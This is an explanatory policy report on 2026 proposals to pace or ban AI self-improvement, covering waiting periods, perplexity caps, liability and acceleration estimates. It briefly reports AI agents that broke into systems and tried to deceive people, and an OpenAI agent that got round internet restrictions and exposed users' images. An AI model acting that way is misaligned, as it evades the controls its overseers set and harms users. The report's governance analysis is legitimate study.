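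According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the statement's signatories asked only for the "technical and governance tools" to carry out a slowdown, not for the slowdown itself. Someone who thought AI was advancing at the right speed could still sign as a precaution. The signatories included senior executives, as Nolan reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies, according to Inc. Russia.

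Altman criticised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. After the break-in, he said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues that companies should slow down now for two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second is that the Hugging Face agents had shown in July how a misaligned group could behave. Amodei acknowledges that those agents did little economic damage, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of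 the internet.

Amodei also thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so researchers could not have learned much from them about controlling dangerous agents. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

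His September plan had three steps. Each company would admit embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Companies would need government support for the second step because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him the same day, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026).

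### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, turns this plan into an outline for legislation. It has five principles, which Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile but detailed account, helps to fill in:

- **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess the risks before each frontier training run, and would disclose serious incidents.
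- **Testing and auditing.** Government testers or licensed private ones would examine each model and could block its release.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to host them.
- **A speed limit.** Developers could not use a new frontier model to improve future models for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
- **Pacing the frontier.** This is the broadest principle, and it takes up the September call for common standards and limits on the rate of progress.

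A developer could still use a blocked model to work on a successor once the waiting period ended, unless Congress let the agency extend it after a failed test.

Amodei wants federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed in most areas, as Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). He still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first.

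### The waiting period and its arithmetic

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. People would have time to study a new model before it began to shape the next one. Anthropic's own, shorter version exempts safety research, so the company can use its best model to look for flaws during the wait.

The delay depends mostly on what researchers do during the wait. Suppose a company takes 120 days to build a successor with the help of its newest model. If all work stopped, a 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 180 days, and a 90-day wait would lengthen it to 210.

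But the company would probably keep working with its previous model during the wait. Suppose research goes two-thirds as fast with that model as with the newest one. In a 60-day wait, the company would get through 40 days' worth of work at the newest model's speed. It would then need another 80 days, so the cycle would take 140 days instead of the normal 120. With a 90-day wait, it would take 150. In general, if *B* is the normal building time, *W* the wait and *s* the older model's relative speed, the cycle takes *B* + *W*(1 − *s*) days, provided the older model does not finish the job before the wait ends.

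| Waiting period | All work stops | Older model a quarter as fast | Older model two-thirds as fast | Older model nine-tenths as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 134 days | 131 days | 125 days | 121 days |
| 60 days | 180 days | 165 days | 140 days | 126 days |
| 90 days | 210 days | 188 days | 150 days | 129 days |

The same wait therefore sets a company back very little when each model is slightly better than the last, and much more when each one is a large jump. This is useful in a rule meant to restrain runaway improvement. It also means a company could reduce the setback by finishing models more often, in smaller steps, so that its researchers always had a fairly recent one to use.

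*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate the total effect. In that model, a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait postpones it by 37 days. The total delay exceeds a single waiting period because the wait recurs with each generation, but it falls well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. The exact figures depend on a model of events that nobody has seen, but the reason for the small effect is hard to dispute: research continues with a model that is only slightly behind.

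Because internal models change constantly, a law would also have to specify when the wait begins and which version it covers. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a LessWrong post by annawang (2026), proposes that the developer send an auditor a hash, a short digital fingerprint of a model's exact weights. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, starting at perhaps 10 and possibly rising to 90. Any later version would need its own hash and wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident.

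Under this design, the company could keep training the model during the wait. The post argues against also blocking training, because companies would then submit fewer versions for testing, and improvements in method would accumulate and later be used all at once. The rule would cover only models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so someone would have to judge what counts as substantial.

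The AI Futures Project has suggested a much stricter version, in which companies could use AI for AI research only if it was trained at least nine months earlier. If a company still finished a new model every 120 days, its research agents would be two or three generations behind.

### Thresholds and caps

A threshold holds a company at a given level of capability until it can show that its safeguards are good enough, whereas a waiting period ends on a set date even if the safety work has gone badly. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed such thresholds on the same day as Amodei's second essay. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), they also suggested a cap on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which developers would raise as they grew more confident in safety methods. They reasoned that people might be unable to control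 a system far beyond their understanding, even if its goals matched human goals. But they did not explain how anyone would enforce the cap, and they gave government no role in it.

A third option is to limit how much capability may grow in a given period. This would allow steady progress and prevent sudden jumps, but regulators would need a unit for measuring growth. Ordinary benchmarks work poorly for this because models soon reach the top score and researchers have to write harder tests. OpenAI has proposed a measure that might last longer.

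### Perplexity as a pacing measure

In the first stage of building a language model, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text and code. Perplexity measures how well it does this on material it has not seen. If the model makes *N* predictions and gives the token that really comes next a probability *p* each time, the log-perplexity is

−(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p*.

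Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity. Suppose a model makes three predictions and assigns the correct tokens probabilities of ½, ¼ and ½. Its log-perplexity is about 0.92 and its perplexity is about 2.5, so on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which Pachocki wrote in November, gives the company's internal scores. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematics problems that the company had been giving its models for over a year. OpenAI expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls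 For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, defined by perplexity and other measurements, and to agree on what they must achieve before crossing it. His example of such a requirement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring (watching a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions). Further limits would follow. He considers this urgent because AI-driven research could produce a wave of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than safety research could respond.

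A government could also use the same figures to cap how fast models improve. For example, if a model stood at 0.76 and the rules allowed an improvement of 0.02 every six months, developers would need 18 months to reach 0.70. Developers can measure perplexity during pretraining, so they could stop before exceeding the limit, which a test of the finished model would not allow.

Perplexity also has an advantage over computing power as the basis for a limit. More efficient methods let a developer build a better model with the same chips, so a computing limit weakens as research advances. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, makes this point in a discussion collected by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

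The measure has serious weaknesses, several of which OpenAI acknowledges. Companies test on different data, so their scores are not comparable. They also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the scores. OpenAI's scores come from its own private code, so outsiders cannot check them. A regulator could solve some of these problems by keeping a secret test set and using a measure that does not depend on tokens.

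A harder problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Later training, and the time a model spends reasoning before it answers, can make it much more capable without improving its score. As thezvi points out, GPT-5.2 is close to GPT-4 on OpenAI's own chart, although it came almost three years later and is far more capable. A perplexity limit would have missed nearly all of that progress. It would probably work only alongside direct tests of what a model can do, including how well it does AI research.

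OpenAI has also put off the political decisions. Its proposal does not define the safety milestone or name anyone to verify that a company has reached it, according to Reuters, as cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

### Orders to pause particular work

A government could also order a developer to stop one job in a data centre, such as a training run or a group of research agents, while customers kept using the company's products. The FRONTIER Act's suspension power could work this way, but only when a catastrophe is imminent. Such an order suits an emergency better than gradual acceleration, because officials must first notice the danger and then identify the work causing it.

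The developer must also be able to stop the work quickly. A legal order to stop would not have helped much in the OpenAI incident in which a flagged run continued for hours. Companies would need tested procedures for shutting down each kind of workload before officials could rely on such orders.

### The delays of 2026

Both leading developers slowed some of their own work in 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped training one of the models involved. In August it paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the company used the pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold.

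In September, OpenAI had to pause again, this time halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models. One agent had found a gap in the company's internet restrictions and used a public chatbot, exposing users' images, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI says the pause put it at a real disadvantage to competitors. The company was evidently willing to stop, but that it had to do so again so soon suggests that two weeks in August had not been enough to secure its systems.

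Anthropic's main delay was to postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did this to improve security and alignment, not in response to an incident. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count is the company's own and does not show how many issues were serious. Anthropic also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

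Anthropic's experimental waiting period is 14 days, much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants Congress to require. He says the company may lengthen it.

It is too early to know how much these delays slowed AI. A delay in pretraining affects models that would have appeared months later, and Anthropic released two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. The rest of the industry also kept going. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For the same reason, one company's delay may affect which company is ahead more than how fast the field advances.

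### Whether the limits are too weak

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the statistician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks Amodei has offered almost nothing. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near a precipice at 90 km/h. He thinks the driver should stop, and that a 14-day wait is like slowing to 85 km/h. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Even if all work stopped during each wait, six waits would add only 84 days.

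Amodei could answer that 14 days is an experiment and that he is asking Congress for much more, but a longer wait also has limits. In the illustration above, where the older model is two-thirds as fast as the newer one, a 60-day wait adds 20 days per generation, or 120 days over six generations. Gaining about a year would require a 180-day wait, and by then the older model would have finished the successor without the newer one's help. To gain more time than that, companies would need to stop some research altogether or meet a safety threshold.

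Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at CAISI who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gives a different reason for acting early. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop later, when it matters most. On this view, a modest wait could be worthwhile even if it gained little time, because companies and officials would learn how to carry out a slowdown. The wait would be much less useful if they treated it as sufficient.

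### Whether the limits would entrench the leaders

Other critics fear that a speed limit would protect the companies asking for it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that large developers can afford lawyers and would help write rules that keep others out. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said after the September essay that companies should police themselves without forming a cartel. Altman has conceded part of this, saying, according to Inc. Russia, that the main difficulty was finding a way to slow down that would neither let the largest developers close the market nor look like collusion.

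The objection applies less to the waiting period than to the other principles. If a law covered only models that advanced the industry's frontier, a company that was catching up would not have to wait. The leader would lose 60 to 90 days of direct help from its best model while its rivals kept working at full speed, which would narrow the leader's advantage. If the law instead covered any large improvement on a company's own last model, laggards would also have to wait and could find it harder to catch up. Audits and risk assessments cost money whatever a company's position, so lawmakers would need to exempt small developers from those duties or help them pay.

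Some critics also suspect that Anthropic missed its schedule and described the delay as restraint, but the timing gives this little support. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, weeks before Amodei's essay, and explained it as a way to protect the model's weights from theft. The disclosure does not prove that pacing was the original motive, since a company preparing to sell shares had other reasons to improve its security.

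Le Pogam also criticises Amodei for paying too little attention to who would control the regulator. An agency that could block releases or extend a wait indefinitely could favour one company or punish another. A fixed waiting period leaves officials less room for favouritism than a licence does, because it ends automatically. But if the agency had no power to extend the wait, it would have to let a model begin work on its successor even if the tests had gone badly. Congress could allow extensions and still limit favouritism by requiring the agency to publish its reasons for each one and letting a court review them.

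## The case for prohibition

Limits on the pace of AI self-improvement eventually let AI systems resume building their successors. Supporters of prohibition would forbid that work, or the systems it might produce, because they do not believe that delay alone makes the result safe. In a statement reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, compares developers to drivers racing towards a cliff, who should "hit the brakes" and not merely ease off the accelerator.

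The argument for prohibition is that losing control of AI could be irreversible. A government can recall a faulty car or repeal a bad regulation, but if people lost control of a system more capable than themselves, they might never be able to correct the mistake. No leading developer claims to have solved AI misalignment. Sanders therefore considers it irresponsible to let companies build more advanced models while their leaders admit that they are losing control, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some of the companies' employees agree. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, calls an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present path, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

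Supporters also argue that a limit that permits recursive self-improvement only postpones the danger. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each generation of models built by AI carries a 2% chance of an irreversible disaster. Over 20 generations, the total risk is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If a speed limit stretched those generations over ten years instead of five, the risk would still be 33%. The limit would help only if researchers used the extra time to make each generation safer. If they cut the risk to 0.5% per generation, the total would fall to just under 10%. Amodei expects an extra year or two to make AI much safer, but supporters of a ban do not want to rely on that.

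Supporters of prohibition also do not trust the companies to stop in time. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause work that got ahead of their safeguards, and claims that none has taken meaningful steps to keep them. That was already an overstatement in early September, because OpenAI had paused some of its training in August. But OpenAI decided for itself when to resume, and within weeks it had to stop again.

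### Conditional and permanent bans

A conditional ban forbids an activity until something specified happens, such as an agency's approval, which might come within months. A permanent ban has no built-in end and stays in force unless Congress passes a new Act to repeal it.

A conditional ban also changes what happens if officials do nothing. Under a 60-day waiting period, a model may start work on its successor unless an official objects in time, whereas a conditional ban requires an official to agree first. An overworked agency would therefore let risky research through under a waiting period and hold up safe research under a conditional ban.

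### Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat whose district is in Silicon Valley, has proposed a conditional ban, the Human Control Over AI Act. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports its main terms from a summary Khanna gave CNBC. The bill would forbid recursive self-improvement. It would also bar a model from rewriting its main goals, or the controls that contain it and shut it down, without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity.

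The agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models and regulate the advanced chips that laboratories use. It would also set standards for isolated test environments and kill switches. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency, unlike the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily agreed to host. Khanna says he based the bill on talks with AI safety organisations, including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rather than on what AI executives wanted.

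Khanna announced the bill on 28 September but had apparently not introduced it by early December. *Press Releases* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ro Khanna, lists a childcare bill he introduced in November but does not mention this one. At a hearing on 4 December, he again called for a worldwide pause on recursive self-improvement and on AI that exceeds human capabilities, according to EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*.

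### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, combine a permanent ban with a temporary pause. Their bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the first summary from Sanders' office, defined this as any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That definition arguably included some models already in use. The bill as introduced instead covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

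The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which, according to Roll Call, include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. This provision matters most for automated research, because a ban on superintelligence alone might take effect only after someone had built it. Casar says the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

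The pause would apply to advanced AI, which the House bill generally defines as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The EU uses the same threshold. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before public deployment.

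The pause could last for years because a cabinet department may be hard to staff. Even CAISI, which is far smaller, has struggled to keep a director. A president could also prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by appointing a secretary to write lenient rules quickly.

Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day. As of early November, both were in committee.

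Sanders had earlier proposed a moratorium on data centres rather than models. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. It would slow the growth of computing power but leave companies free to use what they already had. A developer could still expand automated research by moving chips from serving customers to running its own agents.

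### What the bans would stop

The effect of Khanna's bill depends on how it defines self-improvement. In September, he described it as "AI that can train itself" and said the capability did not yet exist, according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. If his bill uses that definition, its ban on self-improvement would stop very little current work. Engineers could keep using coding assistants, and agents could keep leading tasks, as at AL4. The ban would begin to matter only at AL5, when AI works alone.

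OpenAI uses "self-improvement" in a wider sense that can include research in which people take part. Under that meaning, the same ban could stop much of what laboratories do now. OpenAI's agents already work far longer hours than its researchers, so the company would have to reorganise its research.

The Sanders and Casar pause would stop large training runs whether people or AI did the research. A company halfway through a run would have to abandon it or wait without knowing when it could resume. It could presumably keep selling its released models. But the ban on modification, read literally, would stop it from retraining a released model to remove a dangerous flaw, so it would have to filter the model's output or withdraw the model.

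The table applies the narrow reading of self-improvement to both bills.

| Work in a laboratory | Khanna's bill | Sanders and Casar, during the pause | Sanders and Casar, after the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers use a released coding assistant | Allowed | Allowed, but not to train a covered model | Allowed |
| Agents lead small experiments that people approve (AL4) | Allowed | Allowed below 10²⁵ operations | Allowed |
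| People direct the training of a new frontier model | Needs a licence | Forbidden | Needs a plan filed with the department |
| AI designs and trains its successor alone (AL5) | Forbidden until the agency approves | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The rule on precursor characteristics could forbid much more. An agent that rewrites its own software tools arguably modifies its own functions, and the Hugging Face agents showed that existing models can try to deceive people. A strict regulator might therefore apply the rule to models already on sale. Whether a ban is workable will depend largely on how precisely a law can define these activities.

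The main gap in the pause would be small experiments, which it would not cover. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of capability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fall below the threshold of 10²⁵ in about three years and four months. The department's secretary could lower the threshold each year to prevent this, but only after the department existed. Agents could also use the pause to discover improvements that companies would apply all at once when it ended.

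### Strict liability and criminal penalties

Khanna's bill would introduce strict liability, according to Sina's *美议员提出重磅法案* (2026), a Chinese report based on one by CNBC. Stan mentions only a requirement that companies carry extensive liability insurance before releasing a model, so the strict liability term is less certain than the others.

A victim suing for negligence must show that a company failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability requires showing only that the company's product or activity caused the harm. If research agents escaped from a well-designed test environment and did $50 million of damage to another company, the developer might avoid paying under negligence law by proving that it had followed the best available practice. Under strict liability it would have to pay anyway, which would give it a reason to avoid risky research that it could not make safe.

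The incentive for caution that liability creates weakens as the possible harm grows. If a project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, its expected cost to society is $1 billion. But a company worth $50 billion can lose no more than $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $50 million, a twentieth of the cost to society. Compulsory insurance would narrow the difference, but insurers probably could not cover a global catastrophe, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Liability is therefore useful alongside a ban but should not replace it.

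Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed liability without a ban. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to implement reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. A developer that took reasonable care would not be liable under this part of the bill, even if its agent caused extensive damage.

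Criminal penalties put pressure on individuals. Under Khanna's bill, employees could be prosecuted for disabling safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, or for knowingly deploying an unauthorised system. Deploying a model that destroys civilian populations would be a crime against humanity. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, people who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced and permanent dissolution.

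An engineer who risks prison has a strong reason to refuse an illegal instruction, even at a company rich enough to ignore fines. The same threat could discourage employees from admitting mistakes and evaluators from running useful tests, which sometimes involve removing a model's safeguards to learn what it can do. Khanna's bill would therefore need an exception for authorised testing.

### Objections and answers

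Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. Supporters of a ban can partly answer the claim of infeasibility by pointing out that OpenAI and Anthropic halted or delayed major work in 2026 without lasting disruption. But those companies stopped for weeks and could resume whenever they chose. They would have much stronger reasons to resist a ban lasting years, and a law in one country would not bind developers elsewhere.

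Casar acknowledges that some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Both his bill and Khanna's would have the government seek such agreements and use export controls to restrain foreign developers. Khanna argues that Beijing has its own reason to accept a treaty, since losing control of AI would be even riskier for a closed society. But he concedes that a comprehensive treaty is unlikely soon with Trump in the White House, so an American ban might have to come first.

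Critics oppose a ban partly because they think it would delay medical and economic benefits. Casar replies that his bill would not pause all AI, and that he still hopes for medical breakthroughs. Researchers could keep using existing models and training smaller ones, but they would lose any discoveries that a more capable model might have made possible, and nobody can say how large that loss would be.

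A broad ban could also hold back AI safety research. In Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, a team of Claude agents did far better than two human researchers. A ban on automated research would forbid work like this unless it exempted safety research, as Anthropic's waiting period does. But developers could exploit a broad exemption, because some safety experiments also train models, and a method that makes a model easier to supervise may also make it more useful.

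Even some campaigners for tighter control prefer less drastic rules. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". House Speaker Mike Johnson argues that Congress is less qualified than developers to regulate AI, Common Dreams reports. Casar answers that no other industry sets its own limits according to its own tolerance for risk. The sponsors also want scientists to advise the new department, which would partly address Johnson's concern about expertise.

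Neither ban is likely to become law soon. Trump told the United Nations in September that he would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". The Sanders and Casar bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control the House, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original backer, wants the party to put a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda from the first day.

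Representative Ted Lieu hopes to pass a narrower measure, the AI Kill Switch Act, before January. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems after an incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, so officials could not use it to stop a model used only in-house to build its successor.

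## Will automated research speed up AI progress enough to need special rules?

How strict the rules should be depends partly on how fast AI will advance once it does most of its own research. If progress doubled in speed, existing agencies might cope by working faster. If years of progress took only months, a model could be several generations out of date before a regulator finished reading the first report on it.

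### The feedback loop and what could slow it

A company whose AI could do research as well as leading experts would have an enormous workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate its size from the number of tokens a developer can generate. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, it would have 2 million, whereas frontier companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models. It also assumes that the company would put all its capacity into research, leaving none for customers.

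The feedback loop would enlarge this workforce further, since each doubling of efficiency would let the company run twice as many agents on the same chips. But at least four things would slow the loop. Returns diminish, because researchers find the easy improvements early and extra researchers often duplicate one another's work. Agents also need computing power to test their ideas, and a million of them would have to share the same chips. Some tasks may resist automation, and the rest of the work would then have to wait for people to do them. Finally, adding researchers doesn't shorten some processes, such as a frontier training run, which can last three months or more.

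### How *r* works

Economists summarise the first friction as the returns to research effort, or *r*, which is the number of times AI efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If *r* is 1.5, doubling that total would double efficiency one and a half times, making AI about 2.8 times as efficient.

Suppose AI does all the research and only diminishing returns slow it down. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the doubling before. But the previous doubling also gave the company twice as many agents, so the new one takes

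2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long. When *r* is exactly 1, each doubling needs twice the research and has twice the agents to do it, so progress continues at a steady rate. When *r* is 1.5, each doubling needs only 1.59 times as much research, so it takes 0.79 times as long as the last one. Below 1, progress slows down even though AI is doing everything.

The table starts with software improvements alone doubling training efficiency every 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use for the current rate.

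| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Fifth doubling | Total time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 9.0 months | 32.8 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 4.5 months | 22.5 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.8 months | 18.1 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 1.8 months | 14.9 months |

This version assumes that research goes exactly twice as fast with twice as many researchers. Chan and colleagues use a more general formula, in which each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the last and λ measures how strongly the pace of research responds to the number of researchers. Their average estimates are 1.40 for λ and about 1.39 for *r*, so each doubling takes 0.76 times as long as the last. After about 17 months of full automation, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as it does today.

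That λ is surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes research about 2.6 times as fast, even though some of their work would be duplicated. With the same *r* and a λ of 1, the tenfold acceleration would take nearly two years. In either case, efficiency would have to improve at least several hundredfold first. Computing has physical limits, so *r* must eventually fall below 1, and nobody knows how much efficiency can improve before it does.

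### How far to trust the estimates

The estimates of *r* come from a 2025 study by Ho and Whitfill, cited by Chan and colleagues. Ho and Whitfill used historical data from three subfields of AI and measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the value of 1 needed for acceleration. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last lies entirely above 1, so in two of the three subfields the data are compatible with progress that fades.

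The most serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly over the same period. Some inventions, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, bring large gains only when a developer trains with a lot of computing power. Some of the progress attributed to research in these estimates may therefore have depended on more chips. If so, *r* would be lower in a software-driven explosion, where the supply of chips hardly changes.

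Other problems could make the estimates too low. Most omit improvements made after pretraining. They also treat researchers as interchangeable, although a more capable model might have an idea that no number of weaker ones would reach. Economists have tested the underlying equations only against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates at issue here. On balance, the evidence makes acceleration after full automation plausible, perhaps likely, but is too weak to support a forecast of ten times today's pace.

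### Computing power, data and time

Even a high *r* would not produce an explosion if agents ran out of computing power for experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, a 2025 study by Whitfill and Wu found that this depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

Suppose a company tests its ideas on models a hundredth the size of its biggest one and can run 50 tests at once. If its next big model is ten times larger and the test models must grow in proportion, the same chips can run only five. The limited data available suggest that a software-driven explosion in AI progress is impossible under those conditions. Better algorithms wouldn't remove the limit by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for tests and full training runs by the same proportion. But if small tests remain informative, the company can keep running 50, and the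 limit matters much less. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small models, though other methods may work only on the largest ones. Companies probably have the data to determine how large the tests need to be, but outsiders do not.

Training data could also run short. The supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. A shortage would affect AI research less than most fields, because an agent can change some code, run it and see whether the model improves, while an agent working on biology would often have to wait for laboratory experiments.

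Evidence on the remaining frictions is mostly theoretical. In a July 2026 model of both software and hardware research, Davidson and colleagues found that fast enough automation could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks were hard to automate. No one has good data on which tasks those would be. Developers could partly avoid the wait for long training runs by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, but it is unclear how much they could improve it this way.

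*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, looks for the point at which AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more people or chips. Drawing on that paper, Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached this point but newer systems are probably approaching it.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

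The best evidence on the current speed of AI progress comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

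METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal information. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR staff saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the speedup. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

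That attribution is somewhat uncertain, because AI progress has sped up before for other reasons. In data from 2023 onward, Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models. A new technique can therefore raise an index sharply without AI doing much of the research. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

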